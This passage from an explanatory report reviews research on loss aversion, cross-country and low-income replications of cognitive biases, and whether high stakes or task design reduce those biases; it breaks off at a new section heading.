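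Chapman and colleagues can't tell whether loss-tolerant people lose more because they take more chances, or whether people who have suffered many losses come to mind them less. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* provides evidence against the second explanation. It reports strong to extreme loss aversion among decision-makers in a competitive industry who routinely face losses that could threaten the survival of their business. Those decision-makers had far more to lose than $15, though, so the two results may not conflict.

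### The studies that found loss aversion

The main evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, who collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, and in the version published in 2024 they gave a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. About 94% of the estimates were above 1. Colin Camerer is an author of both this meta-analysis and the survey by Chapman and colleagues.

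The average λ can be almost 2 even if many people are not loss averse. If half of a group had a λ of 0.7 and the other half 3.2, the average would be 1.95, but half the group would be loss tolerant. A few very loss-averse people can also pull the average up, since λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of participants' individual estimates, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

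That removes only part of the conflict, because a median of 1.71 still means that more than half of the participants had a λ above 1. The use of students explains some of the remaining conflict, since about half of the studies used university samples. But Brown and colleagues found that studies of the general population reported a higher λ than studies of students, the opposite of what Chapman and colleagues found.

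Chapman and colleagues' survey is better evidence on this point because both groups answered the same questions. Brown and colleagues compared studies by different teams that used different questions, and the study characteristics they recorded explained only about 14% of the variation between estimates. Chapman and colleagues' student data come from a single university, but across 11 earlier experiments, mostly with students, an average of 33% of participants were loss tolerant, which is close to the Pittsburgh figures.

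Several of the general-population studies also reveal little about how many people are loss averse:

- In the Netherlands, Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues reported a median λ of 2.38 in 2011. But their estimates of the median ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the formula they assumed, and none of their 56 gambles had a negative average result.
- Two other Dutch studies could estimate λ for fewer than 30% of their participants, because the others made choices that no value of λ could explain.
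- In Britain, a 2021 study led by David Blake put λ between 1.21 and 2.41, but for the population as a whole and not person by person.

In a 2023 study of attitudes to uncertainty, Adeline Delavande and colleagues found that 43% of individuals in a representative sample were loss tolerant. That share is lower than in most of the American measurements but well above the 33% average in the earlier experiments.

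### Questions that cannot reveal loss tolerance

Researchers can detect clear loss tolerance only if they offer people gambles that lose money on average. If the worst gamble on offer is an even chance to win or lose $10, people with a λ of 0.5 and people with a λ of 0.95 will both accept everything, and the researcher can't tell them apart.

A list with only one losing gamble can make participants look loss averse when they are unsure. For example, a list might offer six coin tosses that all win $6, with losses rising in $1 steps from $2 to $7. Only the last loses money on average. An unsure participant who stops in the middle, accepting a loss of $4 but refusing $5, will seem to have a λ between 1.2 and 1.5. Chapman and colleagues point to a similar weakness in a widely used list, where participants can show loss tolerance only by choosing the worst option available.

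The range of sums offered can also affect how loss averse people appear. If gains run up to $40 but losses only up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss on the list, while a $20 gain is in the middle of the gains. People who judge each amount against the others on the list will then seem loss averse, even if they would give equal gains and losses the same weight in other settings.

Critics of loss aversion have recalculated its size, and *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) compares three rival estimates. Brown and colleagues' average was 1.96. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 17 articles with a single model and got 1.31. In 2025, Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif used only the gambles in Brown and colleagues' data that had equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. They got 1.07, which did not differ significantly from 1, the value at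 which losses and gains count equally.

New experiments support the same conclusion. FORRT's database of replications has an entry, *Moderating Loss Aversion*, on a 2020 defence of loss aversion by Kellen Mrkva and colleagues. Zeif and Yechiam reproduced that paper's result when they used its original questions. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people, in which gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order.

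Selective publication may have widened the gap between these estimates. Brown and colleagues found that λ was about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they consider the bias modest. Chapman and colleagues noticed that some researchers who found many loss-tolerant participants reported it without comment or in a footnote. They quote the economists Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper, who wrote that estimates far from two "have been eyed with great suspicion".

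The format of the questions is not the full explanation, because Chapman and colleagues offered plenty of losing gambles and 68% of the students who answered the 20 questions were still loss averse. An average λ near 1 can come from a population that is half loss averse and half loss tolerant, which is close to what Chapman and colleagues found, so it does not show that people treat gains and losses alike. Their results also leave much of prospect theory unaffected. The certainty effect, for instance, involves only gains, and λ does not affect choices with no possible loss.

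## Do the biases appear in other countries and among people with low incomes?

Most of the classic biases appear in other countries, and among poor people as well as the better off. Their size varies from place to place, and one was missing among villagers in northern India although students at a nearby university showed it. The studies cover many countries, but the evidence is limited because most participants were young, educated and online.

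### The argument that Western students are outliers

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) gave good reason to expect larger differences in *The Weirdest People in the World?*. They reviewed experiments that had compared populations and concluded that people from WEIRD societies are frequently outliers. They compared industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Western industrialised societies with others, Americans with other Westerners, and educated Americans with the rest. They also calculated that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a person from outside the West.

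Their best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. In data from the 1960s, American undergraduates were fooled more than people in any other society tested, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed this example in 2025, partly because other animals also seem to see the illusion.

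Very little of the review by Henrich and colleagues concerned the biases in this report. Its summary lists nine fields, including visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and the heritability of IQ, but not judgements of probability or choices between gambles. Henrich and colleagues expected people in all societies to share a great deal, but argued that researchers who test only Western students can't tell which findings hold everywhere. This is a reason to test the biases elsewhere, but it doesn't show that people there won't have them.

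Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that psychologists recruit too narrowly but doubted some of the reported differences between populations. They suggested that people in different places may behave differently in economic games because they interpret the situation differently, not because their psychology differs deeply. The same concern applies to tests of bias, since a person who misreads a question can look biased or unbiased by accident.

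### Prospect theory in 19 countries

In 2019 an international team led by Kai Ruggeri gave 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The team left out two questions about holidays and a long one about insurance. The sums were hypothetical, as in the original study, and the team adjusted them to local incomes, so that 3,000 Israeli pounds became $6,000 in the United States.

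Sixteen of the 17 questions had produced a clear preference in 1979, and 15 of those (94%) did so again in the same direction. The theory depends more on contrasts between pairs of questions, such as the two that reveal the certainty effect, than on single questions. Twelve of 13 contrasts replicated.

The contrast that failed tested the reflection effect, the tendency for preferences to reverse when gains become losses. In 1979, 65% of people preferred a 20% chance of winning 4,000 to a 25% chance of winning 3,000, but only 42% preferred the 20% chance when the sums were losses. In 2019 both figures were 51%. The team argued that the problem lies in this pair of questions, because people who have no preference between two gains have nothing to reverse. That may be right, but two other reflection contrasts also failed in some countries, one of them in more than a third. The other ten contrasts,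 including all those for the certainty effect, replicated in every country.

The team compared each country's answers with the 1979 originals and found that 77% of the effects were smaller. Prior knowledge of the biases is a poor explanation for this, because the third of participants who said they had heard of loss aversion chose much like everyone else.

The share of questions that replicated ranged from 69% in Chile to 94% in the countries with the highest rates. The share of contrasts that replicated ranged from 77% in Chile and Bulgaria to 100% in Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong. The 100% rates in mainland China and Hong Kong make it unlikely that these effects are peculiar to the West.

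Part of this range is due to chance. If 58% of people everywhere preferred one option, a sample of 145, the size of the Chilean one, would show a statistically significant majority only about half the time. But on all 17 questions, the strength of the preferences differed between countries by more than chance would explain, although the direction was nearly always the same.

The team also counted how often individuals behaved as the theory predicts. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices, but random answers would often fit it too. In the certainty test, only one of the four possible combinations of answers contradicts the theory, so a person who tossed a coin would fit it three times out of four. A better measure is the share of pairs that prospect theory can explain and expected utility theory can't, which was 47%, compared with the 25% that coin-tossing would produce.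 The effects are therefore common, but on a typical contrast fewer than half of the participants showed the predicted inconsistency.

### Who answered

The team chose countries where its members could find participants. Fourteen of the 19 were European and none was African. The team recruited about three quarters of the participants through personal contacts, social media, online forums and email lists, and the rest through Prolific. It avoided pools of psychology students, but the median age was 29, and 67% of participants had a university education.

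The recruitment method affected the results. All 13 contrasts replicated among people the team recruited directly, but the Prolific participants leaned the opposite way on three questions. If the team had used only Prolific, they would have reported a weaker replication and might have attributed it to the countries studied.

Numeracy may also matter. Millroth and colleagues tested nine of the theory's predicted inconsistencies on an online sample in one country, where nearly three quarters of participants had low numeracy. The most common number of inconsistencies per person was two, and nobody showed all nine. In the 19-country sample, which was probably more numerate, the most common number was five out of 13. This comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it fits the earlier finding that several effects are strongest among people who resemble students.

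### Do biases keep people poor?

If poor people were more prone to biases, that might help to explain why they stay poor. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested for this difference with 15 short questions about ten biases, including framing, loss aversion, base-rate neglect and overconfidence. Nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries took part.

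The main comparison involved 1,458 people who had grown up in poor households. Some still had low incomes as adults. Others, whom the researchers call "positive deviants", now earned more than a threshold set between their country's average income and the typical income in its sample. If resisting biases helps people escape poverty, the positive deviants should have shown fewer biases.

None of the ten biases differed significantly between the groups. The estimates were precise enough to rule out gaps of more than about ten percentage points, but not gaps of five. People with one bias were also not much more likely to have another, which counts against the idea that some people are simply irrational and worse off as a result.

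The questions were very simple, however, and Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have been arbitrary preferences. They dropped questions on mental accounting after concluding that these did not measure it. The same degree of bias could also harm a poor person more than a rich one, which a count of biases can't measure.

Ruggeri and colleagues also conclude that the overall chance of showing a bias did not differ between countries. The rates of individual biases did vary, though. For example, among people who had grown up poor, the rate of base-rate neglect differed significantly from the US rate in 11 of 24 countries, and it was higher in ten of those 11. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

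The largest gaps between countries may not reflect differences in bias. The results imply that about 66% of low-income Turks showed strong discounting of future money, compared with 27% of low-income Americans. Ruggeri and colleagues link high discounting to high inflation. Wanting money now is sensible if it will soon buy much less, and treating that choice as a bias assumes stable prices. The implied rate of loss aversion was 4% in Greece and 64% in the United States. The Greek sample had 51 people, and a gap that large probably has more to do with how the question worked there than with Greeks' attitudes to losses.

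### Questions that travel badly

The Linda problem works only if participants recognise the stereotype behind it. Owsley, Hajimoladarvish and Laumas (2023), in *When Linda Meets Preeti*, found that pilot participants in India and Kenya spread their answers almost evenly over the options, as if choosing at random. In interviews, they said that many of the occupations seemed neither a good nor a bad fit for Linda. A researcher who used the original wording might have concluded that the conjunction fallacy takes a different form there.

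Owsley and colleagues therefore rewrote it. Researchers based in India and Kenya looked for references that would seem foreign, worked out which features each problem needed, and replaced the rest. They tested the new versions on Indian field staff and then on people like the intended participants, and revised these versions after each round. Linda became Preeti, who is 30, studied politics, led the student union and always speaks her mind. Participants ranked five descriptions of her, including "garment retailer" and "garment retailer and volunteers for a local NGO".

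Owsley and colleagues kept revising their questions until they had minimised signs of measurement error, and they counted answers that went against the theory as one such sign. Some of those answers may have come from people who understood the question and did not have the bias. Revising a question until such answers disappear makes the final version more likely to show the effect. This does little to weaken the evidence that the bias can occur in India, but it makes the size of the effect hard to compare with the American one.

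A Polish project illustrates how much small changes can matter. *Conceptual replication study of fifteen JDM effects* (Sobkow, Surowski and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 effects from research on judgement and decision making on 202 paid Prolific users with an average age of 23.5. Psychology undergraduates chose the effects and adapted the materials. Seven effects replicated, five partly replicated and three failed to replicate.

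The successful replications included sunk cost, the less-is-better effect and anchoring. For anchoring, the students replaced American quantities with Polish ones, such as the length of the Vistula. The typical estimate moved 47% of the distance between the low and high anchors, close to the 49% in the original American study. For the less-is-better effect, they raised the prices to realistic sums in zlotys, so the $45 scarf cost 130 zlotys.

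The discount problem did not replicate in Poland, perhaps because the researchers turned a $5 saving into 5 zlotys, worth about $1.30, and hardly anyone thought that worth a walk. Only 19% of people would make the extra trip to save it on a cheap item, and 12% on an expensive one. This gap of 8 points was not significant, but with so few participants the true gap could have been as large as 18 points, and Klein and colleagues had found 17 points in *Many Labs 2*. The Polish result therefore doesn't show that Poles are immune to this kind of framing.

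### Villagers and students in India

Owsley and colleagues gave their adapted tests to two groups of 457 people in the state of Haryana. One group was made up of students at an elite university, and the other of people on low incomes from 14 villages that the researchers picked at random within 35 kilometres of the town of Sonepat. Everyone came to a laboratory and answered on a tablet while an assistant read the instructions aloud in Hindi and English.

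| Test | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy (Preeti): made the error | 58% | 57% |
| Anchoring: rise in estimated price after a high anchor | 720 rupees | 719 rupees |
| Decoy: rise in choices of a bundle when a worse option is added | 21 points | 20 points |
| Default: gain for a charity when its box is already ticked | 8 points | 8 points |
| Present bias: impatient now, patient about the future | 40% | 40% |
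| Disease problem: gap between the two wordings | 9 points | 17 points |
| Mental accounting: gap between losing cash and losing a ticket | 3 points | 23 points |
| Common ratio: inconsistent choices between gambles | 14% | 36% |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer: correct answers | 7% | 40% |

Nine of the 11 tests gave significant results when Owsley and colleagues combined the groups. The other two, which are not in the table, were a test of whether recalling favours changes how happy people say they are and a test of a default setting on a rating scale.

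Mental accounting is treating money differently according to what it was meant for. Participants imagined arriving at a cinema, finding that they had lost either 200 rupees in cash or a ticket worth 200 rupees, and deciding whether to pay for a ticket. Among students, 64% would pay after losing cash but only 41% after losing the ticket, as though the ticket had used up their cinema budget. Among villagers, who were poorer, the figures were 36% and 34%, so by economists' standard they were more rational than the students. Owsley and colleagues point to other evidence that people short of money pay closer attention to small sums and value a rupee the same whatever it was meant for.

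The count of nine relies on a lenient standard for four of the tests. In those four, everybody answered the same questions, and Owsley and colleagues checked only whether the average score was above zero, which could result from a few careless answers. The clearest example is the common ratio test, a relative of the certainty test. It uses two pairs of gambles, so random answers would produce the inconsistent pattern 25% of the time. The students' 36% is well above that, but the villagers' 14% is below it and provides little evidence that villagers have this bias. The Preeti result is stronger evidence, because random ranking would produce the error half the time, and 58% is significantly more than that in a sample of 914.

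The other five tests compared randomly assigned conditions and don't have this weakness. In the anchoring test, though, participants may have taken the figures they read (700 or 1,500 rupees for an unfamiliar blanket) as hints, as participants in the 2014 Many Labs project may also have done.

Owsley and colleagues assigned conditions to whole sessions of about 20 people, not to individuals. With about 23 sessions per group, each condition had only 11 or 12. People in the same session may resemble one another, for example because they came from the same village, and each then adds less new information. A standard formula gives the number of independent people that a sample is worth:

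people / (1 + (people per session − 1) × similarity within sessions)

If only 5% of the variation in answers lay between sessions, each group of 457 people would provide about as much information as 234 people answering independently (457 / (1 + 19 × 0.05)). The researchers allowed for this in their calculations, but they could reliably detect only differences between the groups of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or some 20 points on a yes-or-no question. The framing gaps of 9 and 17 points therefore may or may not reflect a real difference between villagers and students.

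The two groups also differed less in schooling than their circumstances suggest. Villagers averaged 11.7 years of education, and the students, who had not yet finished their degrees, averaged 13.2. Villagers could take part only if they had completed eight years of school, which excluded those with little or no schooling, whose answers might have differed most. Within the sample, people with at least 12 years of education showed larger framing and mental accounting effects than those with less.

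### Choices learned from experience

Almost all these tests describe a situation in words and numbers. People also learn by trial and error which choices bring rewards, and this may depend less on schooling or language. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) tested 561 people on both kinds of choice, in countries including Argentina, China, India, Iran, Japan, Morocco and the United States.

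Participants first learned about eight icons, which always appeared in the same four pairs. In two pairs a win earned 10 points, and in the other two it earned 1 point. Within each pair, one icon won 75% of the time and the other 25%. After participants had made 120 choices with feedback, the researchers rearranged the icons into new pairs and gave no more feedback. One new pair matched the worse icon from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better icon from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75.

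Only 33% of choices went to the icon worth more than three times as much as the other, and most choices were wrong in each of the 11 countries. People had apparently learned how good each icon was compared with the one it was previously paired with, and this misled them when the pairs changed. When the researchers printed the same odds and payoffs on cards, 60% of choices went to the better option.

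Choices between the printed gambles varied much more by country. In the model that Anllo and colleagues fitted, 10 points had a subjective value of about 2.8 points for the typical participant in Chile and 6.2 in Israel. They conclude that learning from experience is stable across cultures and that culture has more influence on choices from descriptions. Prospect theory was developed from studies of choices from descriptions, which may be why its effects varied in size across the 19 countries.

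The claim of stability is weaker than it seems, because each country had only about 51 participants. With samples that small, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if their learning errors differed by about 17 percentage points or more. The error exists in all 11 countries, but its strength may differ between them.

### Different countries, similar people

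Nearly all of Anllo and colleagues' participants had a university education, their average age was 24, and each country's sample came from one city or area, such as Tehran, Chennai or Santiago. Students in Tehran and Paris differ in language and religion, but both have spent many years in classrooms answering written questions. As with the Many Labs samples, similar results among these students are weak evidence about less educated people.

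The larger studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the 2023 study, 79% of participants had completed higher education. In the 2019 test of prospect theory, 86% of the participants in mainland China had been to university, compared with about 15% of the population in the 2020 census. Enke and colleagues offered Kenyan participants more than a month's income, but these participants were students.

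This criticism barely weakens the claim that the biases exist outside the West. The Indian villagers, who were neither students nor online volunteers, showed clear anchoring and decoy effects. About 1,350 people in the 19-country sample had no university education, and the team found no demographic characteristic that consistently predicted choices.

Relying on narrow samples distorts estimates of how large and common a bias is more than conclusions about whether it exists. In India, two groups living within a short drive of each other differed by 20 points in mental accounting, while Klein and colleagues found that only three of 28 effects differed between more and less WEIRD countries. Differences within a country may well be larger than differences between countries. As with American student samples, a narrow sample would overestimate some biases and underestimate others.

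None of these studies set out to recruit people from the small-scale societies from which Henrich and colleagues drew their most striking contrasts, and they reached few adults who cannot read. Testing such people would take more than changing the character's name in the Linda problem, because a problem that states odds as percentages partly tests schooling.

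## Do biases disappear when a lot of money is at stake?

Money makes people think longer about the classic problems, but it doesn't remove the biases. In the most direct test, students in Nairobi who could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer spent about 40% longer on each question than students who could earn a hundredth as much, but they did significantly better on only one of six tasks. In choices with no correct answer, however, people do choose differently when the sums become large.

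### Two versions of the objection

Some economists argue that people will reason correctly if the stakes are large enough. Experimental economists raise this objection against psychologists, who often ask hypothetical questions with no money at stake. Other economists raise it against experimental economists, who usually pay students about a couple of hours' wages, far less than is at stake in choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. Experiments with ordinary laboratory pay can therefore address only the first objection. Testing the second requires sums on the scale of major life decisions, which none of the classic experiments used.

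Both versions assume that money makes people think harder and that thinking harder makes them less biased. If either assumption is false, the bias will persist however much the experimenter pays.

### Preference reversals, from the laboratory to Las Vegas

Economists and psychologists first fought over this seriously in the 1970s, about an inconsistency called preference reversal. It arises when people compare a safe bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. One pair of bets looked like this:

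| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 10 in 12 | 9 chips | 3 chips | +7 chips |
| Long shot | 3 in 12 | 91 chips | 21 chips | +7 chips |

Either preference is reasonable. But many people choose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot when they price each bet separately. Suppose a player values the safe bet at 6 chips and the long shot at 15. A trader could sell this player the long shot for 15 chips, swap it for the safe bet, which the player prefers, and buy that back for 6. The player would end up 9 chips poorer, with neither bet.

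Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They studied 261 male undergraduates, some of whom played the bets for real while others received an hourly wage. They explained the reversal as a kind of anchoring. People who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. The prize has less influence when they choose between two bets.

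Critics could easily object that the students had only small sums at stake, so Lichtenstein and Slovic took their experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes a game with a computer screen, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer. Players bought 250 chips with their own money and decided what each chip was worth. They first chose between bets in pairs and then named a selling price for each bet. The wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played it. Players therefore gained nothing by exaggerating a price and could miss a good sale.

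Forty-four people finished the game, including seven dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. When the bets were favourable on average, players chose the safe bet over the long shot 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 10% of the time, so careless mistakes are a poor explanation.

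Players might also have set high prices because they enjoyed playing and wanted to keep their bets. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included bets that lost money on average. For these bets, wanting to play would have worked against the predicted reversal, but the reversal still appeared in 76% of the possible cases. That figure is less reliable because they had to leave out about a third of the answers, in which players treated one bet of a pair as good and the other as bad.

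They concluded that the bias was "cognitive, not motivational". The casino study shows that people who gamble by choice, with their own money, make the same error as students, but it doesn't show what happens with large sums. Nobody chose the $1 or $5 chips, and most games used 5-cent chips, so players typically bought in for $12.50. They lost $2.36 on average.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected preference reversals to disappear once participants had a proper reason to take care, but the reversals persisted in every variation of the experiments. They also reported that paying participants made reversals more common, although that finding depends on a disputed way of counting them.

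Other changes worked better. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), James Cox and David Grether varied repetition and feedback as well as pay. Reversals still occurred in the first round of an auction, but according to Collins and James (2015), Cox and Grether did make them less frequent. Reversals may therefore be partly due to inexperience.

### What ordinary pay does

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared unpaid participants with paid ones, or lower pay with higher pay. Most often, pay did not change average performance, though it often made answers less scattered, probably because fewer people answered thoughtlessly.

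The effect of pay varied widely around the average. Pay helped with tasks that reward effort. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 checks that accountants might look for in a firm's procedures. Those paid 10 cents for each check they recalled, with bonuses for the best performers, remembered 12.0 on average, against 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. But pay hardly helped people who only had to recognise the checks on a new list (16.3 against 15.8), since looking at a list for longer does little to improve recognition.

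Paying participants sometimes made them less accurate. In another experiment, participants predicted which students had won honours, with the help of a formula that the researchers told them was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents for each correct prediction relied more on their own judgement and got 63% right.

Camerer and Hogarth explain this variety by comparing thinking to production in a factory, with effort as the labour and know-how, such as a formula or a familiar trick, as the capital. Money gets people to put in more effort, but it can't give them much know-how in an experiment lasting an hour or two. It therefore makes little difference when a task is so easy that nearly everyone does well, or so hard that few people have the know-how.

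Camerer and Hogarth also offered a "provocative conjecture" that no replicated study had rejected a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in favour of a well-specified psychological alternative, and then accepted the rational theory at high stakes. The evidence for this is imprecise, because they mostly counted studies they already knew of, and a small study can easily miss a real improvement. They found that going from no pay to some pay mattered more often than raising the pay further, so they predicted that very large sums would probably not do much. Very few of the 74 studies they reviewed involved anything like a month's income.

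### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke and colleagues tested that prediction in 2019 with 1,236 students from the University of Nairobi, where an American research budget could pay for very large rewards. Students could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, similar to ordinary laboratory pay by local standards, or 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student earned 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000. After adjusting for prices and incomes, Enke and colleagues compare the larger bonus to about $2,350 in the United States.

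They tested four biases in six tasks:

- Base-rate neglect, with the mammography problem and a similar one about drunk drivers. Each student answered one in percentages and the other in plain numbers with a diagram.
- Wason's card task, once with numbers and colours and once as a rule about the drinking age in a bar.
- The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
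- Anchoring, with a number that the students could see was arbitrary. The last digit of their phone number determined whether they saw a number near 20 or one near 80. They then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

Every student first answered two questions on one bias, with no bonus on offer. They then learned that they could earn a bonus on two questions about a different bias, one of which the computer would select for payment. Enke and colleagues decided at random whether each session offered a bonus of $1.30 or $130, so the comparison between the two bonuses is a proper experiment. The comparison with no bonus is weaker, because the unpaid questions always came first.

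The students seem to have believed the offer. The laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and in about two thirds of cases students later recalled the exact bonus. They also worked harder for the large bonus, spending 39% (72 seconds) longer per question than they did with the small bonus or none. The increase ranged from 24% for anchoring to 52% for the plain-number version of the base-rate problems.

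Their answers improved much less:

| Task | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Change with a $130 bonus | Largest gain consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, plain numbers | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
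| Card task, drinking age | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

The final column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only CRT scores improved significantly, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%, and rewording the card task raised scores far more than the money did. The large bonus did not reduce anchoring either. With the small bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for each one-unit increase in the arbitrary number, so students who saw a number near 80 guessed about 30 higher than those who saw one near 20. With the large bonus, the increase was 0.51.

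Any improvement from the large bonus must have been tiny for the versions in percentages and in numbers and colours. For the more familiar versions, it could have been as large as for the CRT, because only about 150 students faced each task at each level of bonus. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, since Enke and colleagues assigned the bonus to whole sessions but did not allow for similarities between students in the same session. Even at the upper limits of these intervals, most students would still have got the base-rate problems wrong.

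Experts had expected bonuses to help more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how well people did without a bonus, and offered $100 for the most accurate forecast of the results with bonuses. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. For a task on which 34% of unpaid students succeed, such as the CRT, that would mean success rates of about 43% and then 53%. The actual CRT figures were 38% and 48%, and performance on most other tasks was much further below the forecasts. Nearly all the large forecasting errors were too optimistic, although the forecasters correctly predicted that the biases would not disappear.

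### Effort or know-how

Enke and colleagues think that students failed mainly because they did not know how to approach the problems. Someone who has never learned Bayes' rule, or thought of imagining 1,000 women, has to invent a method on the spot, and an extra minute of thought is rarely enough. In terms of the factory argument, the students had plenty of labour (effort) but too little capital (knowledge of a method).

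The pattern across tasks supports their interpretation. Money helped most on the CRT, where a wrong answer is also easiest to catch. Anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings for the ball can see that the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. The mammography problem has no comparably easy check, so a person who answers 80% can reread the question several times and still find the answer sensible.

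They also found that each additional minute students took was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. But people who are stuck also take longer, which could hide a real benefit of effort. Randomly assigning the bonuses avoids that problem. Across the five tasks with a right answer, the share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points higher with the large bonus than with the small one. That difference could be due to chance, and nearly all of it came from the CRT.

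The students' confidence is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence at 6.2 for the card task, which most of them got wrong in its abstract form, and at 5.3 for the base-rate problems. These ratings barely rose with the bonus. Perhaps the students sensed that their extra effort was not helping. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that students who felt sure of a wrong answer may instead have seen no reason to look for a better one. In that case, part of the problem is that people don't notice they need help, and money alone would not make them notice.

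Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Uri Gneezy reviews experiments in which such rewards impaired memory, creativity and fine movement, a phenomenon known as choking under pressure. In the Nairobi study, which Gneezy also worked on, the average would show little change if some students thought more clearly while others panicked. The students' confidence did not fall as the bonus rose, which is some evidence against this, but the study can't separate the two effects.

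### What the bonus could not buy

The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes, worked alone and received no feedback between questions, whereas a person deciding whether to have surgery can take a week, consult a second doctor and read about other patients. The study therefore shows that money doesn't produce better reasoning on the spot, but not whether people with a great deal to gain would learn the necessary skills or hire someone who has them.

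Camerer and Hogarth raised the same limitation about the whole literature. Laboratory experiments in effect hold know-how fixed, and they thought this could understate the effect of incentives elsewhere, where people have time to take classes, seek advice or practise. Several market experiments suggest that practice matters at least as much as pay. In one, both experience and payment brought prices closer to the level that economic theory predicts, but experience did so more reliably. Defenders of rational choice may therefore be right that people with a lot at stake often do better, even if concentrating harder is not enough. But this applies only to decisions that people can practise or get advice on, and only if they realise that they need to.

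The participants were also students at Kenya's most prestigious university. Without a bonus, they answered 34% of the CRT questions correctly, close to the 36% in other studies, whose participants mostly came from the United States and Europe. A large bonus would probably help people with less schooling no more than it helped these students, because they would have even less know-how to draw on, but the study did not test this.

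### Choices without a correct answer

Large sums do change behaviour in tasks that measure preferences, such as attitudes to risk or fairness. Enke and colleagues left these tasks out. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair, but they did so much less often when Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes in north-east India. Proposers, however, hardly change the share they offer as the stakes rise, according to a 2019 meta-analysis that Gneezy cites.

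Fewer responders turned down low offers because doing so had become more expensive, not because they had become better at reasoning. Gneezy describes this as a rise in the price of fairness. Turning down 10% of several months' income is a far greater sacrifice than turning down 10% of a small sum.

Real money affects attitudes to risk in a similar way. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier gambles. About two thirds were cautious even when every prize was below $4. When Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and 90, people became markedly more cautious. Multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect, which suggests that people are poor at predicting how they would behave with large sums. People also mispredict what they will buy. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer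 or a calculator, but only 9% of those asked to pay did so.

In the experiments on prospect theory, people imagined winning a month's income, and their answers may understate how cautious they would be with that much real money. But greater caution would not explain the certainty effect, which contradicts expected utility theory however cautious people are and also appeared with real prizes of $30 and $45.

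It is harder to tell whether loss aversion disappears at high stakes, because the American survey covered only losses of up to $15 and the students in Nairobi could not lose any money. Researchers can make prizes worth more to participants by working in poorer countries, but they can't easily impose larger losses, because university ethics committees object strongly to experiments in which participants end up losing money. Evidence about large losses therefore has to come mainly from decisions people make with their own money outside experiments.

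## Do artificial tasks create some of the biases?

Changing the task removes or shrinks some biases and leaves others largely unchanged. Overconfidence nearly vanishes when researchers draw quiz questions at random instead of choosing them, but people still commit the conjunction fallacy on randomly sampled questions. More people solve the mammography problem when the figures are given as counts of women instead of percentages, though most still fail. Most people solve Wason's card task when it is about under-age drinking. Choices between gambles often reverse when people learn the odds by trying the options instead of reading about them.

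### Sampling situations as well as people

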